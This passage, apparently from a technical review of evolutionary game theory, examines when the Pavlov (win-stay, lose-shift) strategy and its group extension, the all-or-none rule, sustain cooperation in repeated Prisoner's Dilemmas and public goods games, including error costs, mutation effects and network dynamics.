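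The threshold of 3 comes from the contest between Pavlov and unconditional defection. Each strategy does well where it is already common, and when selection is weak, the one that earns more in an evenly mixed population has the advantage. Pavlov players earn more than defectors when their share of the population exceeds c/(b − c), which is below one half only if b/c is above 3. With strong selection, the threshold rises to about 3.6.

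Tit-for-tat removes this obstacle by invading the defectors, which lets Pavlov invade in turn. Pavlov then only has to resist defectors once it is common, which requires b/c above 2. Tit-for-tat is never selected when all four strategies are available. Selection therefore favours Pavlov over tit-for-tat and defection when b/c is above 2, and favours defection over Pavlov and tit-for-tat when b/c is below 2.

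Tit-for-tat does not always have this role outside the donation game. Two tit-for-tat players average (T + R + P + S)/4, and if this is less than P, defectors do better than tit-for-tat players in any mixture of the two. The second route to Pavlov then disappears, and either Pavlov or defection may win, depending on the payoffs and the strength of selection.

### The challenge from generous strategies

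The four hand-picked strategies leave out some serious rivals, including the zero-determinant strategies that Press and Dyson described in 2012. These strategies let a player impose a fixed linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. In 2013, Stewart and Plotkin showed that the generous members of this family do well in all but the smallest populations and outperform Pavlov in some regimes.

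Generous tit-for-tat in the donation game is an example. Suppose b = 3, c = 1 and the generous player forgives a defection with probability q = 1/3. The generous player then answers each defection with two-thirds of a defection on average. The defector saves 1 but loses 2, a net loss of 1. The generous player loses 3 and saves two-thirds, a net loss of 2⅓. So the other player can't profit by defecting, but the generous player always loses more.

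Imhof and colleagues added generous tit-for-tat to their four strategies, in a population of 10,000 with c = 1 and a baseline fitness of 10. The table gives the percentage of time that each strategy was in control when q was 0.1.

| b/c | Pavlov, without generous tit-for-tat | Pavlov, with it | Generous tit-for-tat | Unconditional defector, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 63.3 | 35.9 |
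| 2.0 | 6.1 | 2.0 | 67.4 | 30.3 |
| 2.5 | 96.5 | 94.5 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 3.0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

At the two lower ratios, generous tit-for-tat is far ahead of Pavlov, and the population mostly cooperates, whereas it would otherwise defect. This depends on generous tit-for-tat being only slightly generous. When q is one-half, its share at b/c = 2 falls from 67% to 6%, and unconditional defectors hold 89%.

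The main objection to generous strategies is that they can't keep out unconditional cooperators. Hilbe and colleagues make this argument about a generous strategy that is just as stable against defectors as an all-or-none rule. In a population using this generous strategy, a player who defects loses more than they gain. Unconditional cooperators defect only by accident, so they earn slightly more than generous players, who sometimes retaliate. Unconditional cooperators therefore spread, and defectors can then invade.

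This objection is weaker when b/c is 2 or lower. The simulations in the table included unconditional cooperators, and generous tit-for-tat still prevailed most of the time. Pavlov's ability to resist cooperators helps little there, because Pavlov can't resist defectors. At 2.5 and above, Pavlov resists both and wins easily, even when generous tit-for-tat is included.

Pavlov also does well when any memory-one strategy can evolve, as long as the cost of cooperation is low relative to its benefit. With a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.2, Baek and colleagues found that players almost always cooperated after mutual cooperation, usually cooperated after mutual defection, and tended to defect when only one of them had cooperated. At a cost of 0.6 (b/c of about 1.7), evolution favoured strategies that kept defecting against themselves.

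### Remembering two rounds

A player who remembers two rounds can punish for longer and so deter defection at a lower b/c. Two rounds have sixteen possible histories, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, deterministic rules. Hilbe and colleagues compared every rule with all the others, at an error rate of 1%, and looked for rules that did strictly better against themselves than any other rule did against them.

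For values of b/c between 1 and 10, only 11 of these equilibria sustained mutual cooperation.

| Type of rule | Number | Cooperation against itself | Minimum b/c |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-none with k = 2 | 4 | 95% | 1.53 |
| Pavlov (all-or-none with k = 1) | 4 | 97% | 2.04 |
| Delayed Pavlov | 3 | 95–97% | 2.02–2.08 |

The four rules of each all-or-none type differ only in how they respond to histories that almost never occur. With k = 2, players cooperate only if their moves matched in both of the last two rounds. After one of them defects by accident, both defect twice before returning to cooperation, for a total of five defections, compared with three under Pavlov. A player who defects on purpose earns T once and P twice instead of R three times, so without errors, cooperation is stable if b/c is at least 1.5. Players using the delayed rules wait one round before punishing.

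This is good evidence that cooperation between players with short memories needs something like Pavlov, at least if their rules are deterministic. But such players won't necessarily cooperate. The same search found 15 equilibria in which players defect against each other and eight in which they switch back and forth between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In a fourth group of equilibria, players can spend long periods in either state until a particular series of mistakes moves them to the other.

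Hilbe and colleagues simulated the evolution of populations of 100 players. They started with unconditional defectors and introduced ten million mutants one at a time. The mutants could cooperate with any probability, not just 0 or 1. When players remembered two rounds, cooperation rose sharply once b/c passed 1.5. When they remembered only one, it rose more gradually and became substantial only above 2.

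In both cases, the most common strategies resembled all-or-none rules. At b/c = 3, however, players with two rounds of memory tended towards the k = 2 version, even though plain Pavlov was also available and stable. Pavlov's success in earlier simulations may therefore be partly due to the one-round limit on memory.

The timing of past moves also mattered. When players remembered only how often each had cooperated over up to three rounds, remembering more rounds no longer increased cooperation much, though players still evolved to prefer cooperating with equally cooperative partners.

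### Larger populations and more mutation

Researchers often assume for convenience that mutations are rare. According to *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), by Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak, this assumption saves computing time because a formula then gives each mutant's chance of taking over. But a strategy that can invade a population of defectors may then take a very long time to appear.

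Nowak's 2026 simulations removed this restriction and used larger populations. Players could use any memory-one rule, and mutants often almost always or almost never cooperated in a given situation. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.0001, payoffs stayed low in many Prisoner's Dilemmas. With 1,000 players and a rate of 0.01, the population reached the maximum payoff in every Prisoner's Dilemma tested, including some in which taking turns to defect yields a higher payoff than mutual cooperation.

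In a donation game where the benefit (b = 1) barely exceeded the cost (c = 0.95), populations of 1,000 cooperated nearly all the time at mutation rates between 0.005 and 0.05 when selection was fairly strong. Frequent mutation helped by supplying strategies like tit-for-tat. Spells of defection lasted around 100,000 generations when mutation was rare, but only a few hundred at a rate of about 0.005.

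Mutation could also prolong cooperation. In the largest of the three populations Nowak compared in detail, with 1,000 players, a moderate mutation rate made cooperative spells about two and a half times as long as when mutation was very rare, apparently because a varied population drifts more slowly towards unconditional cooperation. With 100 players, more mutation only shortened these spells, and too much mutation ruined cooperation in populations of any size.

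These results weaken the case that cooperation needs a b/c well above 1 to evolve. That conclusion depended largely on assuming small populations and rare mutation. The results do not change the conditions under which Pavlov itself is stable.

Pavlov's own role in this success is doubtful. Nowak also ran simulations with only the sixteen memory-one rules whose probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, a set that includes Pavlov. These populations did not reach the maximum payoff in any Prisoner's Dilemma. The choice of games largely explains this failure. The payoffs were R = 1 and P = 0, with T and S varying in whole-number steps, so T was at least 2. With errors, Pavlov is stable only if 2R exceeds T + P, which here requires T below 2, so it could not have been stable in any of these games. The donation games among them all had a b/c of 2 or less, so the result is not evidence against pure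 Pavlov at a b/c of 3.

Softened versions of Pavlov also probably don't account for the cooperation at c = 0.95. To resist defectors there, such a rule can cooperate after mutual defection with a probability of only about 0.05. At the error rate used, 0.0001, two players with this rule would recover from accidents so slowly that they would cooperate only about 93% of the time, while Nowak's populations of 1,000 reached about 97%. With a similar probability of forgiveness, generous tit-for-tat would lose only about 0.2% of cooperation to accidents. Nowak also reports that cooperation usually collapsed because reciprocators drifted into being too lenient, the typical weakness of generous strategies.

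### Which strategies can appear, and who can copy them

A simulation can show that a path from defection to Pavlov exists under given assumptions, but it can't rule out that a strategy the researcher left out would do better. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that models often restrict the set of strategies to keep the mathematics manageable. The reversals in the four-strategy model show how much this restriction can matter. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* proposes that the strategies in a model should be unbiased and computationally equivalent, so that the choice of strategies does not determine the result in advance.

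The results also depend on how mutants arise. Nowak's process became much less effective when it drew each probability uniformly from the whole range instead of favouring values near 0 and 1. In other studies that Nowak reviews, García and Traulsen found less cooperation when mutations changed deterministic strategies one step at a time, and Stewart and Plotkin found that cooperation was harder to evolve when mutants differed only slightly from their parents. The share of runs that end with Pavlov therefore depends partly on which new strategies mutation produces, and is not an estimate of how common the rule is among people or animals.

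Most of these models also let players copy a successful strategy exactly, although people see only each other's moves. Kim and colleagues worked out what happens when newcomers watch a population and then choose the best reply to the strategy they think it uses. The newcomers see enough rounds to know how often the population's members cooperate, but not enough to learn how those members respond to rare mistakes.

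A newcomer who sees almost nothing but defection cannot tell whether the players are unconditional defectors, Grim players or users of (0, 1, 1, 0), a rule that cooperates only after the players' moves differed. If all three seem equally likely, Pavlov is the best choice when b/c is above about 2.06, because it can exploit (0, 1, 1, 0) almost indefinitely, although it loses to defectors. A population of defectors could move to Pavlov without tit-for-tat because newcomers misjudge the defectors' strategy.

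Staying there is harder, because newcomers who see almost constant cooperation cannot distinguish Pavlov players from unconditional cooperators or from users of (1, 1, 1, 0), who defect only after mutual defection. If newcomers again consider all three equally likely, they choose Pavlov only when b/c is above 4.5. At lower ratios they choose (0, 0, 0, 1), the rule that exploited Pavlov in the 1993 model. Both thresholds depend on newcomers' prior beliefs, and those who are sure they are watching unconditional defectors will defect too.

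## Extending Pavlov to a group: definition, stability and the cost of errors

Winning and losing are easy to define for two players, because any aspiration level between P and R counts T and R as wins and P and S as losses. A group of five has ten possible payoffs, five for contributors and five for defectors. The two sets overlap, and no single level divides them into wins and losses in the way Pavlov requires.

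In the five-player game with r = 3 and c = 1, each player earns 2 if everyone contributes and nothing if nobody does. Suppose every player counts a payoff above 1 as a win, and one player defects by accident. The defector earns 2.4 and the other four earn 1.4 each. All five have won, so they repeat their moves, and the defector keeps earning more than the 2 it would get under full cooperation.

Raising the level to 1.5 solves this problem. The four contributors now count 1.4 as a loss and stop contributing, everyone earns nothing for a round, and then all five contribute again. But the higher level causes a different problem when only two members contribute. The three defectors earn 1.2, which is now a loss, so they start contributing just as the other two stop.

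No level makes every contributor in a mixed group switch and every defector stay, because it would have to be above 1.4, which a contributor earns in a group with one defector, and below 0.6, which a defector earns in a group with one contributor. In general, a suitable level exists only if r is below n/(n − 2). This is always true in groups of two or three, but in groups of five or more it is true only when r is too low for the resulting rule to be stable.

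Players can instead compare their payoffs with one another's. In a mixed group, every defector earns c more than every contributor, so the defectors have won and the contributors have lost. Hilbe and colleagues interpret the group version of Pavlov this way in their 2017 study of longer memory. When everyone has earned the same, no one has won or lost, and players following the rule cooperate.

### The all-or-none rule

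Pavlov's other description, "cooperate only if both players made the same move", is much easier to extend. Under the all-or-none rule, a player contributes if all n members made the same move in each of the last k rounds, and otherwise defects. The shared move can differ between rounds, since a round counts as unanimous whether everyone contributed or nobody did. The direct counterpart of Pavlov has k = 1, which is assumed below unless another value is given.

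The name "all-or-none" comes from Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, but the rule is older. Hauert and Schuster studied it in 1997 under the name Pavlov, according to Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2015), who call it win-stay, lose-shift in *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games*. Earlier work on groups had mostly extended tit-for-tat, so that players contribute if at least M members contributed in the last round. No choice of M produces the all-or-none rule, because its users contribute after a round with no contributors but not after a round with one.

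The table follows a group of five all-or-none players, again with r = 3 and c = 1, after one member defects by accident.

| Round | Moves | Payoff of the member who slipped | Payoff of each other member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CCCCC | 2 | 2 |
| 2 (accident) | DCCCC | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| 3 | DDDDD | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | CCCCC | 2 | 2 |

A group of any size repairs the error in as many rounds as a pair does. All members respond to the same fact about the last round, so they always intend the same move. If someone slips again in round 3 and contributes, the round is mixed and one more round of defection follows. The group also recovers if a member misreads a unanimous round as mixed. That member defects alone, everyone sees a mixed round, and the usual repair begins.

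The number of defections, however, grows with the size of the group. After one member slips, every member defects in the next round, which makes n + 1 defections including the slip. That is three in a pair, six in the group of five and 101 in a group of 100. In the example, the member who slipped loses 1.6 over rounds 2 and 3 and each of the others loses 2.6, for a total loss of 12.

Players can follow the rule without seeing each other's moves, because anyone who knows r, c and n can tell from their own payoff whether the round was unanimous. This is harder in a large group, where one player's move changes the others' payoffs less. With r = 3 and c = 1, a single defection lowers everyone else's payoff by 0.6 in a group of five but by only 0.03 in a group of 100.

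### Three requirements that lead to one rule

Hilbe and colleagues reached the same rule by listing three things that a robust cooperative strategy should do and asking which strategies do all of them.

- Mutual cooperation: players who have been contributing together continue to contribute.
- Error correction: if all members use the strategy, they return to full cooperation within k + 1 rounds, whatever has happened before.
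- Retaliation: a player who contributed while at least one other member defected then defects for the next k rounds.

They proved that every strategy meeting all three requirements is equivalent to the all-or-none rule with the same k. Two strategies are equivalent if they prescribe the same moves in every situation that their users can keep encountering when errors are very rare.

For k = 1, consider a round in which some members contributed and others defected. Retaliation requires the contributors to defect in the next round, and error correction requires full cooperation to return in the round after that. If any of the earlier defectors contributed in the next round, that round would also be mixed, and its contributors would have to defect in the following one, which would prevent full cooperation from returning on time. So the earlier defectors must defect again, and everybody must contribute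 after the resulting round of mutual defection. Together with the first requirement, this determines the response to every possible round.

Dropping any one requirement allows other strategies to qualify. Unconditional cooperators meet the first two but never retaliate. Grim players continue to cooperate and do retaliate, but can't correct an error.

As expected, Pavlov passes this test, because the researchers derived the requirements from its strengths in the two-player game. They also prove that no other strategy passes. The theorem is only as persuasive as its requirements, and retaliation is the most demanding of them. Hilbe and colleagues acknowledge that it excludes strategies that punish after a delay. It also excludes strategies that tolerate a few defectors, because one defector in a group of 100 must provoke the same response as 99. The question of tolerance hardly arises in a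 pair, where there is only one other player, but in a large group it determines how much damage mistakes do.

### When it pays to keep contributing

To find out when the rule is stable, suppose for now that nobody makes mistakes, that the game is very long, and that all members but one use the rule. After a unanimous round, the others will contribute. If the remaining player also contributes, they earn (r − 1)c in this round and the next. If they defect, they earn rc(n − 1)/n now. The others will then defect in the next round, and the player should do the same, because contributing alone would lose money and prolong the punishment. The player therefore earns nothing in the second round, after which cooperation resumes. Contributing is at least as good if

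2(r − 1) ≥ r(n − 1)/n, which means r ≥ 2n/(n + 1).

Hilbe, Wu and colleagues credit this condition to their 2014 work. For n = 2 it gives r ≥ 4/3, which is equivalent to the familiar b/c ≥ 2 in the donation game. The minimum r rises to 1.67 for n = 5 and 1.82 for n = 10.

The minimum never reaches 2, so r = 2 is enough for a group of any size as long as errors are negligible. This holds even though a contribution of 1 returns only 0.02 to the person who makes it when r is 2 and n is 100. Players keep contributing because a defection loses them more in the next round than it saves. The defector saves almost c, but then all the others withhold their contributions as well, and the defector misses out on (r − 1)c, which is exactly c at r = 2. This loss doesn't shrink as the group grows, because more players withhold.

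With a longer punishment, the player gains once and loses k times. Hilbe and colleagues showed that the all-or-none rule is a subgame-perfect equilibrium if k is at least as large as the gain from defecting alone in a cooperating group, divided by the difference per round between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the public goods game this is

k ≥ (1 − r/n)/(r − 1).

Solving for r gives a minimum of (k + 1)/(k + 1/n), which is always below 1 + 1/k. For any group size, r = 1.5 is enough when k = 2, and r = 1.34 is enough when k = 3. The general condition also covers dilemmas whose payoffs do not rise linearly with the number of contributors, provided that everyone gains when others cooperate, defectors earn more than cooperators in a mixed group, and mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.

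When another round follows with probability δ, the second round in the calculation for k = 1 counts δ times as much as the first. The rule is then stable if δ is at least (1 − r/n)/(r − 1). In the group of five with r = 3, a one-in-five chance of another round is enough.

In an equilibrium of this kind, no player can gain by deviating, but some deviations may leave a player's payoff unchanged. In an endless game, a player who departs from the rule only a finite number of times has the same long-run average payoff as everyone else, so such players can drift into the population. Hilbe and colleagues found that all-or-none rules become evolutionarily stable, in the strict sense that every rare mutant does worse, if players value later rounds slightly less than earlier ones and k is large enough.

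### What mistakes cost

The error-free condition makes group size look almost irrelevant. Mistakes change this, and the definitions above are enough to calculate by how much.

Since all members intend the same move, a round is unanimous if nobody slips or if everybody does. The probability of this is

u = (1 − ε)ⁿ + εⁿ,

whether they intended to contribute or to defect. They therefore intend to contribute in a share u of rounds. A member contributes with probability 1 − ε in those rounds and, by accident, with probability ε in the others. The overall rate of cooperation is

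u(1 − ε) + (1 − u)ε.

Mistakes also weaken the incentive to contribute. If a player defects on purpose while the others intend to contribute, the round can still turn out unanimous if only this player slips or if everyone except this player slips. This happens with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻¹ + (1 − ε)εⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting this probability from u gives w, the amount by which a deliberate defection reduces the chance that the group will try to cooperate in the next round.

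The defection saves c(1 − r/n) and, with probability w, costs (r − 1)c in the next round. (Both amounts shrink by the same factor, 1 − 2ε, because intended moves sometimes fail, so the factor cancels.) Contributing is at least as good if w(r − 1) ≥ 1 − r/n, which means

r ≥ (1 + w)/(w + 1/n).

| Group size n | Cooperation, ε = 0.001 | Cooperation, ε = 0.01 | Minimum r without errors | Minimum r, ε = 0.01 |
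|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.7% | 97.1% | 1.33 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 99.4% | 94.2% | 1.67 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 98.9% | 89.6% | 1.82 | 1.90 |
| 50 | 95.0% | 60.3% | 1.96 | 2.58 |
| 100 | 90.4% | 36.9% | 1.98 | 3.66 |

The first row matches the figures Hilbe and colleagues computed for Pavlov in a pair: a cooperation rate of 0.971 and a minimum b/c of 2.041, which corresponds to an r of 1.342.

With a 1% error rate, all-or-none players do nearly as well in a group of five as in a pair, but a group of 100 spends most of its time defecting. The cooperation rate depends mainly on nε, the average number of slips per round. When slips are rare, it is about 1 − (n + 1)ε, because each slip leads to n + 1 defections. To cooperate as often as a pair with a 1% error rate, a group of 100 would need an error rate of about 0.03%.

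All-or-none players recover quickly from a single error, which fits Pinheiro and colleagues' statement that such players can easily sustain unanimous cooperation even when they make errors. But at the 5% error rate used in that study's comparison of group sizes, the formula gives 75% cooperation in a group of five and only 59% in a group of ten. The researchers note that larger groups can expect more errors per round.

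The minimum r rises because a deliberate defection becomes less likely to change what the group does next as the group grows. In a group of 100 with a 1% error rate, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the other 99 members will defect by mistake in a given round. The group will then defect in the next round anyway, so a player who defects on purpose loses nothing by it. With r fixed at 3, the rule remains stable in groups of up to 72 members, but a group of that size cooperates less than half the time.

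Longer punishment strengthens the incentive to contribute, but it also increases the loss from each slip. When k is above 1, players contribute only after k unanimous rounds in a row, so uᵏ replaces u in the formula for the cooperation rate. One slip leads to kn + 1 defections if no others occur. With k = 2, a mixed round always prevents cooperation in the next round. It also prevents cooperation in the round after that if the group would otherwise have cooperated, which has probability u. In the stability condition, w(1 + u) therefore replaces w. For a pair with ε = 0.01, this gives a cooperation rate of 0.952 and a minimum b/c of 1.526, which again match the values that Hilbe and colleagues report.

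| Group size n | Cooperation, k = 1 | Cooperation, k = 2 | Minimum r, k = 1 | Minimum r, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.1% | 95.2% | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.6% | 1.70 | 1.39 |
| 10 | 89.6% | 81.2% | 1.90 | 1.50 |
| 50 | 60.3% | 36.9% | 2.58 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 36.9% | 14.1% | 3.66 | 2.96 |

Doubling k reduces cooperation about as much as doubling the size of the group. In a group of five, this loss may be acceptable if r is between 1.39 and 1.70, where the shorter punishment would not deter defectors. In a group of 100, doubling k achieves very little, since the players would hardly ever cooperate.

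Hilbe and colleagues conclude that cooperation is feasible in principle in any multiplayer dilemma, as long as the players have reason to remember enough past rounds. This holds if errors are negligible. But with an error rate of 1% and a group of 100, the all-or-none rule cannot be stable if r is below 2.70, however long the punishment lasts. Errors interrupt cooperation so often that a defector loses little even if the others respond by defecting forever.

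### One member who does not follow the rule

Even when the rule is stable, a member may abandon it anyway, at a cost to the others.

Suppose one of the five players is an unconditional defector and the other four use the all-or-none rule, with r = 3, c = 1 and no errors. Whenever the four contribute, the round is mixed, so they defect in the next round. That round is unanimous, so they contribute again, and the group alternates between four contributors and none. The defector earns 2.4 and 0 in turn, averaging 1.2, while the others earn 1.4 and 0, averaging 0.7. Under full cooperation, all five would earn 2 per round.

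The defector loses by defecting, as the stability condition implies, but the other four lose even more. They cannot punish the defector without also punishing each other, and doing so lowers their own payoffs. In a two-player game, an unconditional defector harms only one Pavlov player.

The table shows the average payoffs as more members become unconditional defectors, which helps determine whether the remaining four should keep following the rule.

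| All-or-none players in the group | Average payoff of each | Average payoff of each unconditional defector |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0 | – |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| 1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 | – | 0 |

The first player to give up the rule sees their payoff fall from 2 to 1.2. The second player's payoff rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and every later one also gains 0.2. Once one member always defects, the rest can no longer sustain full cooperation, so each does better by always defecting too, and they all end up with nothing. The incentive to follow the rule therefore depends on every other member following it, and a larger group is more likely to contain someone who won't.

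An unconditional cooperator is harmful for a different reason. Suppose four all-or-none players and one unconditional cooperator are all contributing, and someone defects by mistake. The four then defect, but the cooperator continues to contribute, so the round is mixed and the four defect again. Full cooperation returns only after all five defect in the same round, which requires the cooperator to defect by mistake. Since a mistake by any of the five players ends full cooperation but only the cooperator's mistake can restore it, the group cooperates fully only one-sixth of the time in a very long game with rare errors.

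The rest of the time, the cooperator earns −0.4 and the others earn 0.6 each. Over the whole game, the cooperator averages 0 and the others about 0.83. Pinheiro and colleagues observe that all-or-none players can resist an influx of unconditional cooperators because they exploit them efficiently. The cooperator does earn less than the others in its group, and far less than all-or-none players in a group of their own. But while a Pavlov player in a pair gains from exploiting a cooperator, the exploiters here lose more than half of what they could have earned, because they share the benefit of one contribution instead of five. In any group of three or more where the rule is stable, players never earn more by exploiting a lone cooperator than by cooperating, and they earn less in all but one borderline case.

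### A rule derived from symmetry

Sasidevan and Sinha (2016), in *Co-action provides rational basis for the evolutionary success of Pavlovian strategies*, extended Pavlov to groups with a rule other than all-or-none. They arrived at it by asking what rational players would do if they took their similarity into account.

Pavlov's responses follow from co-action, in which players in identical positions assume that they will all reason identically and therefore adopt the same strategy. If two players both cooperated in the last round, their positions are identical, so they compare only mutual cooperation with mutual defection and choose to cooperate. The same reasoning makes them cooperate after both defected. If only one defected, their positions differ, so they return to ordinary self-interested reasoning and both defect.

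With more players, those who cooperated in the last round form one bloc and those who defected form another. Each bloc chooses a single move for all its members, and the two blocs play against each other as two self-interested players would. If everyone made the same move, there is only one bloc and it cooperates, as under the all-or-none rule, but mixed groups behave quite differently from how they would under that rule.

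Sasidevan and Sinha work this out for a game in which each player plays every other player one-on-one and makes the same move against all of them. They set S and P to 0 and assume 2R > T.

| Number of players | Cooperators now | Cooperators in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 or 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 if 3R ≥ 2T, otherwise 2 |
| 5 | 1 or 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 5 if 4R > 3T, otherwise 3 |

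Under co-action, a lone defector in a group of five continues to defect because no other player would switch with it. The other four continue to cooperate because they would earn less if they all defected. This happens in the public goods game with r = 3 and c = 1, where the defector earns 2.4 in every round and the others earn 1.4. The group returns to full cooperation only after another mistake, whereas under the all-or-none rule everyone would be earning 2 again two rounds after the first mistake.

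This tolerance keeps four out of five players contributing after an accident and prevents a persistent defector from ending the group's cooperation. Sasidevan and Sinha conclude that cooperators always form a majority, but their own results include one exception. A group of four can remain split evenly between cooperators and defectors if T is more than 1.5 times R.

The main objection is that two people thinking alike does not mean that one person's decision changes the other's. Each of the four cooperators could earn more in the current round by defecting alone, and standard game theory predicts that a selfish player would notice this. The derivation also doesn't consider whether a player could profit by deviating over several rounds. It yields Pavlov for a pair whenever 2R exceeds T, but a patient player can exploit a Pavlov partner at some of those payoffs, such as T = 5.5, R = 3, P =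 1 and S = 0. Co-action explains why similar players might find Pavlov reasonable, but it does not show that the rule is safe against players who reason differently.

### Many players who meet in pairs

Computer scientists have studied another extension, in which many players interact but only two at a time. The players form a network, and at each step two linked players, chosen at random, play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player has one current move and uses it against whoever comes next. Both players then apply Pavlov, so two defectors both switch to cooperation, while a cooperator and a defector both end up defecting.

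Without errors, any connected population eventually reaches full cooperation and stays there, because two cooperators who meet both keep cooperating. In simulations, Kittock found that the time to full cooperation grew moderately with the number of players on a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, but exponentially when everyone was linked to everyone else. Dyer and colleagues proved both patterns in *Convergence of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2002). Mossel and Roch's *Slow Emergence of Cooperation for Win-Stay Lose-Shift on Trees* restates the results as on the order of n log n steps for a ring of n players and at least on the order of 1.1ⁿ steps for a fully linked population.

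The slow case follows from how the number of defectors changes at each step. If a share d of a large, fully linked population is defecting, two defectors meet with probability d², which reduces the number of defectors by two. A defector meets a cooperator with probability 2d(1 − d), which increases it by one. The expected change per step is therefore 2d(1 − 2d). This is positive when fewer than half the players defect and negative when more than half do, so the share of defectors stays near one-half. The population reaches full cooperation only through a long run of chance meetings that overcomes this tendency, and such a run becomes exponentially less likely as the population grows.

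On a ring, defectors sit next to each other, and long rows of them tend to break up. A row of ten defectors, for example, has nine links inside it, where an encounter turns two defectors into cooperators, and only two links at its ends, where an encounter adds one defector.

Under the all-or-none rule, a lone mistake in a public goods game among 100 people leads to only one round of defection. If the same 100 people meet in random pairs, and any two of them can meet, the player who makes a mistake turns the next person they meet into a defector. The chance that these two then meet each other before either meets a cooperator is only 1 in 197, so defection almost always spreads further. Pavlov's repair depends on players responding to the same event at the same time, as they do in the public goods game, but players in random pairs respond to different encounters. Two Pavlov players who take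 turns have much the same difficulty.

Mossel and Roch showed that cooperation can emerge slowly even when the number of links per player is limited. They studied trees shaped like caterpillars, in which each player in a central chain has a fixed number of outlying partners. If that number is large enough, the time to full cooperation grows exponentially with the size of the tree. When a central player defects and few of its partners do, it mostly meets cooperators and turns them into defectors one after another. Even if a central player and its outlying partners all come to cooperate, defection can spread back to them from a neighbour in the chain. Cooperation is also exponentially slow on expander graphs, networks in which every moderately large set of players has many links to the rest.

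These results assume that players are paired at random. *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma on a Cycle* (Dyer and Mohanaraj, 2011) reports that Istrate and colleagues found that the population may never reach full cooperation if an adversary can choose the pairs.

Dyer and Mohanaraj also examined whether players on a ring could use the softened rule (1, 0, 0, x), which reduces losses to unconditional defectors. They proved that the players still reach full cooperation in about n log n steps if x is at least 0.87, but take exponentially long if x is small enough and everyone starts by defecting. At x = 0, which is Grim, a single initial defector turns the whole ring to defection in roughly n²/2 steps. The proofs don't cover the values of x between these ranges, but simulations suggest that the change from fast to slow is abrupt.

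## Evolutionary simulations in groups

When errors are negligible and r is at least 2, no member of an all-or-none group can gain by abandoning the rule, however large the group. But a stable rule may never become common. Two teams simulated evolution in groups of different sizes, and their results seem to conflict. In 2014, Pinheiro and colleagues found that the all-or-none rule prevailed in groups of every size from two to ten. In 2015, Hilbe and colleagues found that selfish strategies gained ground as groups grew. Much of the difference comes from the teams' assumptions about the value of a contribution when more people share it.

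### Two studies with different answers

Simulations of larger groups go back to the 1990s. *An experimental study of n-person iterated prisoner's dilemma game* (1995) reported that cooperation was less likely to emerge in large groups than in small ones. In 1997, Hauert and Schuster varied the number of players, up to five, and the number of rounds they remembered, calculating payoffs from the Markov chain of play. They found that Pavlov played an outstanding role, and that pairs that remembered two rounds evolved strategies resembling the all-or-none rule with k = 2. Cooperation was also harder to achieve in larger groups, so Pavlov can be the best cooperative rule available to a group and still not produce much cooperation.

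Pinheiro and colleagues let players respond to the total number of contributors in the last round, including themselves. A deterministic rule specifies an opening move and a response to each of the n + 1 possible totals, so there are 2ⁿ⁺² rules: 16 for a pair, 128 for a group of five and 4,096 for a group of ten. All the rules competed in a population of 100, in games of 25 rounds on average, with a 5% error rate and r/n fixed at 0.85. Mutations were rare enough that they could calculate how much of the time each rule would dominate the population.

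The researchers then examined the response to each number of contributors separately. At least three-quarters of the time, the population's rule was to contribute after a round in which everyone or no one had contributed. After mixed rounds the usual response was to defect, though less consistently in larger groups. Because these results average each response separately, they could arise without many players using the exact all-or-none rule. But when the researchers counted whole rules, the all-or-none rule and its minor variations were again the most common.

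Hilbe and colleagues allowed any memory-one rule, so a player's chance of contributing could depend on their own move and on how many others had contributed in the previous round. In a group of n players, such a rule has 2n probabilities. The simulations started with a population of 100 defectors and introduced ten million mutants one at a time, with each mutant's probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The multiplication factor r was 2.4 for all group sizes.

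The researchers measured the all-or-none rule's success by how often the population used one of the 1% of strategies closest to it. Without selection, this would happen 1% of the time. It happened more than 20% of the time in groups of fewer than five and 12% in groups of seven, so selection favoured the rule at every size. However, average payoffs were close to the maximum of 1.4 in small groups and much lower in large ones. Unconditional defectors became more common as groups grew, as did extortionate players, whose rules ensure that they always earn more than the group's average.

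The 1% of strategies closest to the all-or-none rule vary widely in behaviour. In a group of seven, a strategy has 14 probabilities. If closeness means straight-line distance, a strategy at the edge of that 1% typically differs from the rule by about 0.4 in each probability. A population can therefore count as near the rule without cooperating reliably.

### What a contribution is worth in a larger group

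With r/n fixed at 0.85, a player who contributes 1 gets 0.85 back, so defecting saves 0.15 whatever the size of the group. Full cooperation earns each member 0.7 in a pair, where r is 1.7, and 7.5 in a group of ten, where r is 8.5. With r fixed at 2.4, full cooperation earns each member 1.4 in a group of any size, but a contributor gets back 0.8 in a group of three and only 0.34 in a group of seven. Larger groups therefore have much more to gain from cooperation only if r/n is fixed. If r is fixed, their members just have a stronger temptation to defect.

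The effect is clear when all-or-none players compete with unconditional defectors. Pinheiro and colleagues found that, in groups of five, all-or-none players tend to die out below a certain share of the population and to take over above it. This critical share was lower when r was higher.

A short calculation gives the critical share for a very long game without errors, if groups form at random from a large population. Suppose a share x of the population uses the all-or-none rule and everyone else always defects. In a group with at least one defector, all-or-none players contribute every other round. Each of them would earn c(1 − r/n)/2 more per round by always defecting. If the other n − 1 members all use the rule, a player who also uses it earns (r − 1)c per round, whereas a defector in the same position would average only rc(n − 1)/(2n). The two strategies do equally well when

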